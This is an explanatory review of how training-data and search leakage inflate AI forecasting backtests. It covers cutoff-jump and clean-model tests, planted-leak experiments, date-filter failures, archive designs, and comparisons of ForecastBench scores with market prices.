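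The method covers only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues' models wrote almost nothing that broke the rules, but their scores still showed signs of knowledge of later events. A backtest with a low leaked share may therefore still be affected by leakage, though a high share is good evidence against a backtest.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Another common check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the evaluator suspects that it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie tried this kind of check on five models that should all have passed, because every question resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Zhang and Stadie scored each model by how much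 its Brier score improved on the crowd forecast's, then compared the earlier half of its questions with the later half.

Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An evaluator would have accused all four of leakage. Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to recency, since a model knows most about the world near its cutoff and its knowledge gradually goes out of date. Similarly, a person who stops reading the news can forecast next week better than next year. This advantage is legitimate, but it looks the same as leakage in a comparison of earlier and later scores.

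The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period to test. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, from March to July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. They take this as support for both recency and the stated cutoffs, but it supports recency better. GPT-5's stated cutoff is 17 months before March 2026. If its training data had continued for a few months past that cutoff, leakage would have raised its scores at the start of the long period but not in the short one. The 30-day margin is also smaller than the buffer that Paleka and colleagues recommend. A little leakage may therefore have contributed to the original differences, though it would have to affect four models from different developers to explain them all.

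### Why scores alone can't measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie prove that this problem can't be solved by collecting more scores. On average, for questions of a given age and difficulty,

observed loss = honest loss − leakage.

Here the honest loss is what the model would have scored using only permitted information. The two assumptions are that leakage never makes the average score worse and that it stops at the cutoff. The honest loss may change over time in any way.

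Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its training cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Perhaps nothing leaked, and the model did better on the earlier questions because it knew more about that period. Perhaps leakage lowered its score on them from 0.20 to 0.15. Or perhaps the earlier questions were harder, and leakage lowered its score on them from 0.30 to 0.15. The two averages fit all three explanations equally well. Without leakage, the earlier score could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions would make the 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow that range.

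An evaluator can narrow the range of possible leakage by assuming, for example, that the model's honest forecasts would have scored at least as well as always saying 50%. Its honest loss would then be at most 0.25, and leakage at most 0.10. But the scores provide no evidence for that assumption. The theorem also means that equal scores on both sides of the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage, because leakage may have made up for worse honest forecasts of older events.

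An evaluator could try to measure the honest loss directly by training the same model again without the later text. Researchers have trained models on text that stops at a chosen date, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this requires a new model for each date and works only for people who control the training. An outside evaluator of a commercial model needs another reference for comparison.

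### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

An evaluator who knows a model's training cutoff can compare its scores on questions that resolved just before and just after that date. Without remembered outcomes, the two scores should be almost the same, because the model's other knowledge fades gradually, while its memory of outcomes stops abruptly at the cutoff. If its Brier score is 0.17 for questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.20 for those just after, the difference of 0.03 measures the leakage near the cutoff. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

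Measuring leakage by the jump in a model's scores at its training cutoff assumes that nothing else changes suddenly on that date. The evaluator can test this by looking for jumps at other dates, where there should be none, and by checking that the result stays similar after small changes to the cutoff or to the number of days included. The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To correct a whole backtest, the evaluator would have to extend the later trend backwards and assume that scores would have followed it without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with programming problems, the corrections for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the shape of the trend and how much later data they used.

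A small jump at the cutoff doesn't rule out larger leakage for earlier outcomes. The training data may contain few articles about an outcome that became public a week before the cutoff, so the model may have learned it less well than older ones. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff are also practically settled before it, such as an election with a decisive lead in the polls. A model can do well on those without having seen the outcomes, which makes the jump smaller.

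### Comparing with a clean model

An evaluator can estimate how performance would change over time without leakage by testing a second model whose training data contained none of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test scores 0.14 on earlier questions and 0.20 on later ones, while the second model scores 0.19 and 0.22. The second model got worse by 0.03 without leakage, so the evaluator attributes the other 0.03 of the tested model's change to leakage and adjusts its earlier score from 0.14 to 0.17. Cohen and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared American stock analysts with British ones after a rule change that affected only the Americans.

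The two models can differ in ability, because constant differences cancel out, but their performance without leakage must change by the same amount between the two periods. If the clean model is very weak, it may gain almost nothing from recent news, so its scores hardly change and the tested model's larger gain from recency is counted as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tested Qwen3.5, they estimated leakage of 0.020 with GPT-5 as the clean model and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the clean model gains more from recency than the tested model, the leakage estimate is too low.

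The evaluator can't fully test this assumption, because she never sees how the tested model would have scored before the cutoff if it hadn't learned the outcomes. She can check whether the two models' scores change at the same rate in a later period whose outcomes neither model learned in training. Zhang and Stadie found that the scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 changed at different rates, although the difference would exaggerate leakage rather than hide it.

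### Asking the question in different words

An evaluator who doesn't know the model's training cutoff and has no clean model can still look for signs of partial leakage by asking the same question in several wordings that reveal nothing about the answer, averaging the forecasts to remove the effect of wording, and comparing the average with the outcome.

Suppose a model's honest forecast would be 50% on every question in a set, and a leak moves each forecast halfway to the outcome. The model then gives 75% to the events that happen and 25% to those that don't, so its high forecasts are always too low and its low ones always too high. Zhang and Stadie measure this pattern by the covariance between the forecast and the remaining error, which is 0.0625 here and would be zero for an honest, calibrated forecaster. It would also be zero for a model that had memorised every answer, because no error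 would remain. The jump at the cutoff would be largest for such a model, so checking for a jump covers the case that the covariance misses.

The covariance doesn't measure how much the score improved, and miscalibration easily distorts it. Language models are often overconfident, which makes their high forecasts too high and turns the covariance negative. The evaluator must first correct the model's calibration using questions that can't have leaked. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on Qwen3.5, they found a significant sign of leakage with one standard correction but not with another, so they treat paraphrasing only as a secondary way to detect leakage.

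### Planting leaks on purpose

To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie created a case in which they knew whether each model had been trained on the outcomes. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens (short pieces of text), mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions. One model's documents stated the outcomes, while the other model got the same documents with the outcomes removed. They chose 988 questions that the original model couldn't already answer confidently and correctly, and randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of documents about it.

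Both copies of the model therefore gained the same recent background, but only one could learn the outcomes. The copy that could not learn them still beat the original model's Brier score by 0.036 on these topics, which confirms that recent background can improve a score substantially without leakage.

The leak added to this, and the difference between the two copies grew with the number of documents about a question. It was −0.003 (effectively zero) with no documents, about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. Even at 64 documents, the estimated extraction weight was 0.42, so the model was still far from simply reproducing the outcomes.

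The gains were largest on the questions that the copy without outcomes forecast worst. With 64 documents, the leak improved the score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The w(2 − w) formula predicted most of the results well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had seen. An evaluator who corrected the scores on those questions with a single extraction weight would subtract too much.

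Zhang and Stadie also tested both copies as if they didn't know which one had the outcomes, looking for a jump at the date where the planted outcomes stopped. They found a jump of 0.052 in the copy with outcomes and 0.012 in the other. They found no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. The method found the leak and its date, but the jump was more than twice the true gain, which averaged 0.024 per question.

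Much of the difference came from an unexpected bias toward answering no. The answer to 83% of the planted questions was no, so the copy that learned the outcomes became more inclined to answer no to every question. This barely hurt its scores on the earlier questions, where most answers were no. After the cutoff, 36% of the answers were yes, and its Brier score worsened by 0.028. The jump combined better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it. Zhang and Stadie therefore call a jump in a real model a contamination "footprint". It measures the total effect of the leaked data around the cutoff, which may be more or less than the gain on the leaked questions.

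The experiment used one base model, light further training, and documents in a few fixed styles, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models, though the basic pattern probably does. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models whose makers had inserted exam questions into the original training data a known number of times. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

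### What the methods found in released models

Zhang and Stadie first tried the methods on older models where other evidence already pointed to leakage. They used programming problems dated by the contest in which they appeared. Compared with models whose cutoffs came after all the problems, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its own. Neither model showed a significant drop at the other dates tested.

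They found much less in forecasting. They compared four models with two others around each model's own cutoff, and five models with GPT-5 around July 2025. In the table, positive estimates suggest leakage. The last column gives the effect size that each test would detect 80% of the time.

| Model | Reference | Estimated leakage | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
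| Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | GPT-5 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the positive estimates is significant. But the tests could easily miss leakage of 0.04, and some could miss 0.10. The planted leak produced a jump of 0.052, and only three of the nine tests had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. These results therefore rule out only severe leakage, and only if the comparisons are fair. The significantly negative estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 suggest that GPT-5 may not have been a good match for them.

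The comparisons with GPT-5 would also miss any leakage that was equally strong before and after July 2025. Qwen3.5's developer gives its training cutoff only as 2026, so its training data may cover outcomes from both periods.

GPT-5.5 was the exception when Zhang and Stadie used a better reference. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the questions resolved, which can't contain remembered outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over such forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models fell by 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The estimate in the first comparison was only 0.034, but both reference models in it had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have learned many of the same outcomes, and any leakage they shared with GPT-5.5 would cancel out.

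The evidence for a leak is fairly good but rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The jump remained when Zhang and Stadie used a narrower or wider range of dates, and a steady difference in recency between the models explained hardly any of it. The method also produced smaller false signals, with jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. When they moved the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier, the result was inconsistent with a single break in December, but that test had only 18 questions from before the new date.

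Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a footprint and "not an accusation". A model can learn outcomes from ordinary news without anyone at OpenAI intending to improve its forecasting scores. The jump in the planted experiment was more than twice the true gain, so adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's Brier score on older questions would not reliably give the score it would have earned without knowing the outcomes.

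## Backtests that leak outcomes through search and through the choice of questions

An evaluator can keep most remembered outcomes out of a backtest by using only questions that resolved well after the model's training cutoff. But most forecasting systems also search the web, where the outcomes are easy to find. Evaluators usually try to hide them by limiting searches to pages dated before the as-of date.

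### Following one question through a search

On 18 November 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether another state would join NATO before 2024. Finland joined on 4 April 2023, so the question resolved yes. Suppose an evaluator now asks a system to forecast the question as of the day it opened.

| Step | What the system does | How the answer can get in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes search queries | a model that remembers the outcome may search for Finland |
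| 2 | gets a list of pages dated before 18 November 2021 | the search engine may have the wrong date, and it ranks old pages by their importance today |
| 3 | downloads the pages | it gets each page as it looks now |
| 4 | reads them and states a probability | the model may notice what a recent page leaves out |

The date restriction applies only in the second step, and only to the search engine's date for the page. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that got past the restriction for this question. The page, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker of candidates in the 2020 US election, gave 2020 as the date of its last update, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A system that also checked the date printed on the page would still have accepted it.

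An honest forecast of 10% would have had a Brier score of 0.81. After reading that sentence, the system could forecast 98% and score 0.0004.

### How often date filters fail

To find out how common such pages are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and about 100 from DuckDuckGo, restricting both searches to dates before the question opened. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (directly reveals the answer).

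| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with usable results | 393 | 389 |
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page directly revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These figures count the questions that had at least one leaking page among the hundred or so pages collected, and many systems read far fewer pages. If three of 100 pages reveal the answer and a system reads ten at random, it has a 27% chance of seeing at least one. But systems open the pages that look most relevant, so the real chance is probably higher.

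Older questions leak more, because publishers have had longer to change the pages. Later information appeared in 46% of the pages Google returned for questions opened in 2021 and in 27% of those for questions opened in 2025.

The NATO page had a wrong date, and El Lahib and colleagues found three other ways for later information to get in. Publishers update old pages. For a 2021 question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a database of missile tests that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Websites also put boxes of related articles next to old ones. A 2016 article returned for the same question didn't reveal the answer, but a box on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal that an event didn't happen by leaving it out. For a 2021 question on whether the United States and Iran would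 be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025 that showed no war.

A search engine can also leak outcomes through its choice of old pages, even if nobody has changed them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. They can't prove that later events caused these rankings, but a better explanation is hard to think of. Checking each page for later information wouldn't catch this leak.

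### What the leaked pages were worth

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the pages from Google helped gpt-oss-120b forecast. They used 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff. For each question, at least one page directly revealed the answer. The model forecast every question several times, with a different group of pages each time.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
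|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Pages with at least a weak clue | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Pages with at least a major clue | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Pages directly revealing the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

More than 70 clean pages hardly helped the model, while about five strongly leaking ones more than halved its score (lower is better). A developer who compared the system with and without date-filtered search might have concluded that the system was good at research. With strongly leaking pages, half of the forecasts were within about 12 percentage points of the outcome. A few large errors raised the mean, probably because the model misread or distrusted some pages.

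The gain would be smaller over a whole backtest, because all 93 of these questions had a page with the answer. If 41% of questions had such a page and the system always found it, and scores on the other questions did not change, the average score would improve by about 0.055, which is still large enough to change the ranking of many systems.

The experiment probably overstates the difference between clean and leaking pages, because gpt-oss-120b was both the judge and the forecaster. If it misreads a harmless page as revealing the answer, it puts the page in the leaking group, then makes the same mistake when forecasting and gives a confident forecast that happens to be right. If it overlooks a clue, it puts the page in the clean group, then overlooks the clue again when forecasting. Another model might have found the clue and scored better with the "clean" pages.

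The judge model also had each question's outcome, so it may have graded some good early predictions as leaks. To check its grades, two people graded 134 pages. Its grades matched theirs 76% of the time, counting the two lowest grades as one, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. This suggests the main result is sound, but using a different judge would have been a better test.

### Questions that give away their own answers

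A backtest can leak outcomes even if the system never searches. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks you whether humans will find alien life before 2040. You can work out that the answer is yes, because otherwise the traveller wouldn't yet know how to mark your forecast. Similarly, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an evaluator could use the question in a 2025 test only if the answer was no.

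The NATO question had the same problem for a while. It could resolve yes at any time but could resolve no only on 1 January 2024. An evaluator who collected resolved questions in July 2023 would have included it only because the answer was yes. A model with access to the date the test was built could infer the answer. Without that date, a model would still do well by leaning towards yes on all such questions, and a developer who tuned a system on them would train it to predict yes too often.

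Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known 2024 dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. They recommend using a question only once every possible answer could have been confirmed. For the NATO question, that means waiting until January 2024, even though Finland joined nine months earlier. By waiting, the evaluator loses some recent questions, the ones new models are least likely to have seen in training.

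Writing questions from news articles causes a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a dataset that includes a question nobody would have thought to ask in October 2024, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November. They found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. Its makers had added altered versions of questions with the opposite answer, but many were still too specific. Companies also get little news coverage after they close, so a test written from later articles is unlikely to include a question about a closed company's revenue, although a forecaster a year earlier could reasonably have faced that question.

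Sometimes a question's wording contains the answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, cite a dataset in which more than 40% of the selected questions had this flaw before its makers edited them. For their own benchmark, FABench, they look for events in calendars and news published before the as-of date. For economic statistics, they set the threshold by a fixed rule, such as asking whether growth will exceed the previous quarter's figure. But they acknowledge that people or models who could see the outcomes wrote some questions in the first release.

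### Copying other people's forecasts

Many backtest questions come from forecasting platforms, where a system may find what people predicted. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold Markets question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A system is allowed to use probabilities from before the as-of date, so copying one doesn't count as seeing the outcome. But if a system matches human forecasters by copying them, the match isn't evidence of its own forecasting skill. If the page shows the market's final price, a system that copies it is copying the outcome.

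FABench rejects pages from known prediction-market sites, though a news article that quotes the odds could still get through. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, instead gives his system the crowd's probability and checks whether the system's forecasts are more accurate than that probability. On 200 questions from markets and forecasting platforms, the system's Brier score was about 0.026, compared with 0.034 for repeating the crowd, and the difference could be chance. On questions about data series such as share prices, which had no crowd forecast, it scored about 0.139, clearly better than the 0.174 for historical frequencies. Most of the evidence for the system's own skill therefore comes from the data-series questions.

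### Filtering pages in layers

Since a date restriction isn't enough, Murphy adds three more safeguards. A language model reads each search result and rejects any that contains information from after the as-of date. Tools that fetch data series stop at the same date. The system can't open web addresses given in the question, because those pages often show the outcome.

Murphy then had a model from a different developer check 2,272 search results. It classified 341 as leaks, of which the filter had removed 320. The remaining 21 made up 1.5% of the results that the system saw, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions on which it had searched the web, or 18%. A single leak may be enough to reveal an outcome, so the share of questions affected is a better guide to the danger than the share of pages. Neither figure measures how much the leaks improved the forecasts.

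The filter also removed 577 of the results that the second model labeled clean, or 30% of them. In one case it rejected a page about the usual weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025. The second model made mistakes too, such as counting an article as a leak because the title of a link on the page had a later date. No person checked the verdicts, so the true number of leaks could be higher or lower than 21.

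A data series that stops at the as-of date can still contain figures that were revised later. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer give the original numbers. A backtest set in 2000 could therefore include the revised earnings under the correct dates.

### A filter that knows the answer

A filter can detect leaks more easily if it is given the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its filter the question, the as-of date and the outcome. The filter removes anything dated after the as-of date and anything that states or strongly implies the outcome. This catches pages such as Yahoo Finance's price histories, which have old addresses but contain tables that run up to the present.

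In one test, GPT-5.4 forecast the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. Its forecast was exactly right, at $249.41, in all three runs with the open web, but its forecasts with the filter were $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. Over 61 questions, the filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 10 without any tools, 35 with the filtered web and 69 with the open web. The fall from 69 to 35 may overstate the leak, because the filter also removed some permitted evidence.

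Chai and colleagues checked the filter by labelling samples of search results and full pages without seeing its decisions. The table compares their figures with those of Murphy, who used labels from a model.

| Filter | Leaks let through | Clean items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy, search results | 21 of 341 | 577 of 1,931 |
| Chai and colleagues, search results | 2 of 26 | 4 of 124 |
| Chai and colleagues, full pages | 0 of 41 | 14 of 109 |

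The perfect record on full pages comes from only 41 leaks, so the true miss rate could still be several per cent. One of the two missed search results concerned which film would lead a box-office chart in March 2026. The result was falsely dated 2019, but its text listed the winner, *Hoppers*, first among that month's films.

Giving the filter the answer creates a new problem, because what the forecaster can read now depends on the outcome. Two days before the Oscar nominations, *Variety* predicted that *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. The film was nominated, so the filter blocked the article as a leak. Suppose six critics had predicted a nomination and four had predicted against it. If the filter removes three of the six correct predictions, the model gets three predictions for and four against. Had the Academy left the film out, the filter might have removed some of the four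 instead. In both cases the remaining articles favor the wrong answer, and the test understates the model's skill.

The blocking could also hint at the outcome. When the filter rejects a full page, the model gets a message that access is restricted. If several articles predicting a nomination were blocked and those predicting a snub were not, the model could guess that the nomination had happened.

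Chai and colleagues say that blocking too much is safer than blocking too little, because the model can usually find similar evidence elsewhere, whereas one leaked answer invalidates the test. They also found a correlation of 0.92 between filtered backtest scores and scores on live questions. This is encouraging, but the 11 data points come from only five forecasting methods, three of which they ran three times each. Also, a leak that helped every method equally would not change the correlation.

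### How deleting pages biases a test

Even a filter with no access to the answer can distort the evidence by deleting a page. Suppose a 2021 article reported that Finland had no plans to join NATO, and the publisher added a paragraph in 2023 to say that it had joined. A filter that reads the current version will correctly reject it. But a forecaster in 2021 would have read the original and lowered their forecast. Without the article, the system gives a higher probability that Finland will join and gets a better score than it would have earned at the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that deletion can overstate a system's ability in this way.

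The ideal fix is to replace the current page with the version from the as-of date. FABench does this for Wikipedia, which stores every revision of every article. Most websites don't, so for other pages Wang and colleagues use a reviewing model that isn't given the question or the outcome. It checks only whether the text was public before the as-of date, so it would let the *Bugonia* prediction through. If it finds later information or can't establish the timing, FABench withholds the whole page from the system. FABench also withholds the search engine's titles and summaries, because the engine generates them when the search is run.

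In one set of runs, the reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, including some legitimate ones with unclear dates. Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more effort. It reached the same decision on 95.7% of them and found later information in only 14 pages that it had first let through. But a model checking its own work may repeat its mistakes. The same risk arose when gpt-oss-120b judged the pages it would use for forecasting.

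### Frozen archives

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by saving web pages before anyone knows the answer. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gave each of several hundred questions its own collection of tens of thousands of saved pages, which later edits and new sidebars can't change. FutureSearch, which runs the benchmark, says the third edition has 1,907 questions, but its leaderboard lists 2,386.

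The evaluator has to collect the pages while each question is open, so nobody can now build such an archive for last year's questions. The system can also read only the pages the evaluator saved. This limit may hurt performance less than one would expect. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) found that systems with a frozen archive performed about as well as systems with the live web on 89 research tasks, though these weren't forecasts. Wildman and colleagues report that their backtest gives results comparable to those of forecasts on questions that were still open. A small leak could contribute to that agreement by making up for missing pages.

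Search rankings may leak outcomes. Bench to the Future's search tool runs a live Google search and keeps only archived pages, so a page that later events made prominent can still rank first. FABench avoids this by searching its own archive of 20 million news pages with a word-matching formula that uses word frequencies from before the as-of date. *ForecastGym* (2026) stores what each search provider returns at set times and adds the outcome only after the question resolves, so a replay can use the original search results.

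*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of about 220,000 Reddit posts and 18 million comments from January 2024 to January 2026, drawn from monthly copies that other researchers had saved. The database checks the exact time of every item before returning it, so the date limit doesn't depend on instructions to the forecasting model. Eight of nine models got better Brier scores with the archive than without it. Qwen3-32B had the largest proportional improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179.

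Hindcast prevents outcomes from leaking through search, but its choice of questions still leaks them. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 Polymarket questions that had resolved yes or no. A language model searched the archive for evidence on each, and they kept only questions on which it found strong support for the actual outcome. Suppose Reddit users favor the correct answer on 60 of 100 questions. A model that follows them would get 60% right on the full set, but 100% if the evaluator kept only those 60 questions.

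The effect is much weaker than that, since no model got more than 73% right with the archive. Fans' enthusiasm made the models worse at predicting which songs would reach number one. But the improvement from reading Reddit would probably be smaller on questions chosen without knowledge of the outcomes. Qwen3-32B, which gained the most, had also selected the questions, so it may have found the same convincing posts when selecting them and again when answering them.

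In the original set, 83% of questions had resolved no, but Ye and colleagues also balanced the answers so that 106 of the final 216 questions resolved yes. This stops a model from doing well by always saying no, but it penalises forecasters who know how rarely such events happen. Someone who gave every question a 17% chance would have a Brier score of 0.14 on the original questions and 0.35 on the balanced ones.

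Wang and colleagues compared a frozen archive directly with a filtered live search, using eight models and 287 questions with an as-of date of 1 July 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of about 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive, 0.174 with the filtered web and 0.173 with both. The archive alone gave the models about four fifths of the improvement they got from using both, so most of that improvement can't have come from pages written after the as-of date.

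All eight models did slightly better with the filtered web than with the archive. Wang and colleagues found that adding the web helped most on technology, health and culture, where company and regulator websites often have details that news reports leave out. Those details may explain the difference, or the reviewer may have missed a few leaks. Adding the web to the archive didn't significantly change any model's score, so if leaks got through, their average effect was probably small.

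## Testing forecasting and advisory AI so that access does not pass for skill

An evaluator can do without archives and filters by running a live test, which Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard. But a live test is reliable only when nobody knows the outcome yet. An AI adviser that reads a client's mail may learn of a decision weeks before the public, and a live test will score its answer as an accurate early forecast.

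### How ForecastBench runs a live test

ForecastBench gives AI systems a new set of open questions every two weeks. Karger, Chen and colleagues (*ForecastBench*, 2024) wanted a test that wouldn't become outdated as training cutoffs moved forward, and that would be hard to manipulate, since developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their systems' accuracy. The table follows one round, using the timetable for new entrants in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds).

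| Time | What the organisers do |
|---|---|
| 10 days before the due date | draw the questions from a large bank |
| Due date, 00:00 UTC | publish the 500 questions |
| Due date, 23:59:59 UTC | stop accepting forecasts |
| 1 day later | publish every team's forecasts |
| 14 days later | start scoring the questions that have resolved |
| 50 days later | add the team to the main leaderboard |

Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program generates the other half from templates and public data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the original design, the program takes the same number of questions from each source, spreads them across topics, and sets eight forecast dates for each data question, between a week and ten years ahead.

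These rules prevent most of the ways forecasters can manipulate their own records. A team can't choose its questions, and the benchmark fills in a default forecast for any the team skips, so hard questions stay in the record. Karger and colleagues chose a large question set and a one-day deadline partly to keep people from answering by hand. Publishing the forecasts the next day prevents later editing, as publishing a hash would.

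Some questions take years to resolve, and until a market question resolves, the original design scores each forecast against the previous day's crowd forecast. A system that forecasts 95% when the crowd forecast is 30% gets a provisional Brier score of 0.42, which falls to 0.0025 if the event happens. Provisional scores therefore reward agreement with the crowd, and only resolved questions can show that a system was more accurate than the crowd.

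### How much a forecast adds to the market price

Each market question has a price from the day the organisers selected it, and many entrants see that price before they forecast, so they can do fairly well by repeating it. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026), the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price exactly.

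ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score of the market price on the due date, to allow for the difficulty of the questions. Its human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people who have consistently done very well in forecasting tournaments. On the 57 market questions that have resolved since they made their forecasts in July 2024, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The benchmark then adds the market's average score over all questions, 0.0769, and converts the total to an index:

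100 × (1 − √(−0.0173 + 0.0769)) ≈ 75.6.

Epoch AI explains that on this scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The table gives the results for August 2026, when Cassi, a system from the company of the same name, had the highest score.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
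| Copying the price in the question set, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows come from an experiment that the organisers repeat in every round, running their own models on the same questions with and without the price. Seeing the price raised the models' scores from little better than guessing to respectable, but they would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged. Someone who saw only the 68.1 might have attributed it to the models' judgement.

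Of the 527 entries that Dominus could test, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Others had singled them out before the analysis, so Dominus also reports their results without the correction. The chance of doing as well with no real advantage over the price was 0.4% for Cassi and 1.7% for the superforecasters.

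Copying a public price doesn't break any rules, but the client could have looked it up for free. If insiders have been trading, a system that copies the price also benefits from their access to the outcome.

### What the latest standings show

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It named systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Two years earlier, the best models had only matched the median of members of the public.

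"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a test with few questions will fail to distinguish forecasters who differ. The superforecasters have not made forecasts since July 2024, so the institute compares them with systems that answered other questions in other months. It says this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they usually work in teams and do better that way. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

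Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant who points out that, with enough entries, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Luck is a less convincing explanation now that several developers have reached that level.

The published index is also a poor guide to changes over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their difference from the market hadn't changed. The score fell because the formula adds back the average market score, which had risen as newer, harder questions were included. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are from the same day.

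### The Metaculus tournaments

The Metaculus Cup puts people and AI systems in the same contest. Metaculus holds three cups a year, each lasting four months, and opens about four new questions every Monday. Forecasters can change their answers until a question closes, and the platform averages their scores over time.

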